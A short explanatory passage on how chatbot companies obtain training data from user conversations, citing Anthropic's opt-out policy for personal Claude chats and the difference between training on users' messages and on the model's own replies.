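Companies with popular chatbots have a much larger supply of conversations. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on new and resumed chats from personal Claude accounts unless users turned the setting off. If users allowed training, it would keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change didn't apply to business accounts or to developers using Claude's API. With permission to use a chat, the company could train on the user's messages, Claude's replies, or both. The user's messages can add new subjects and corrections, whereas teaching the model to copy Claude's replies would train it on its own writing.
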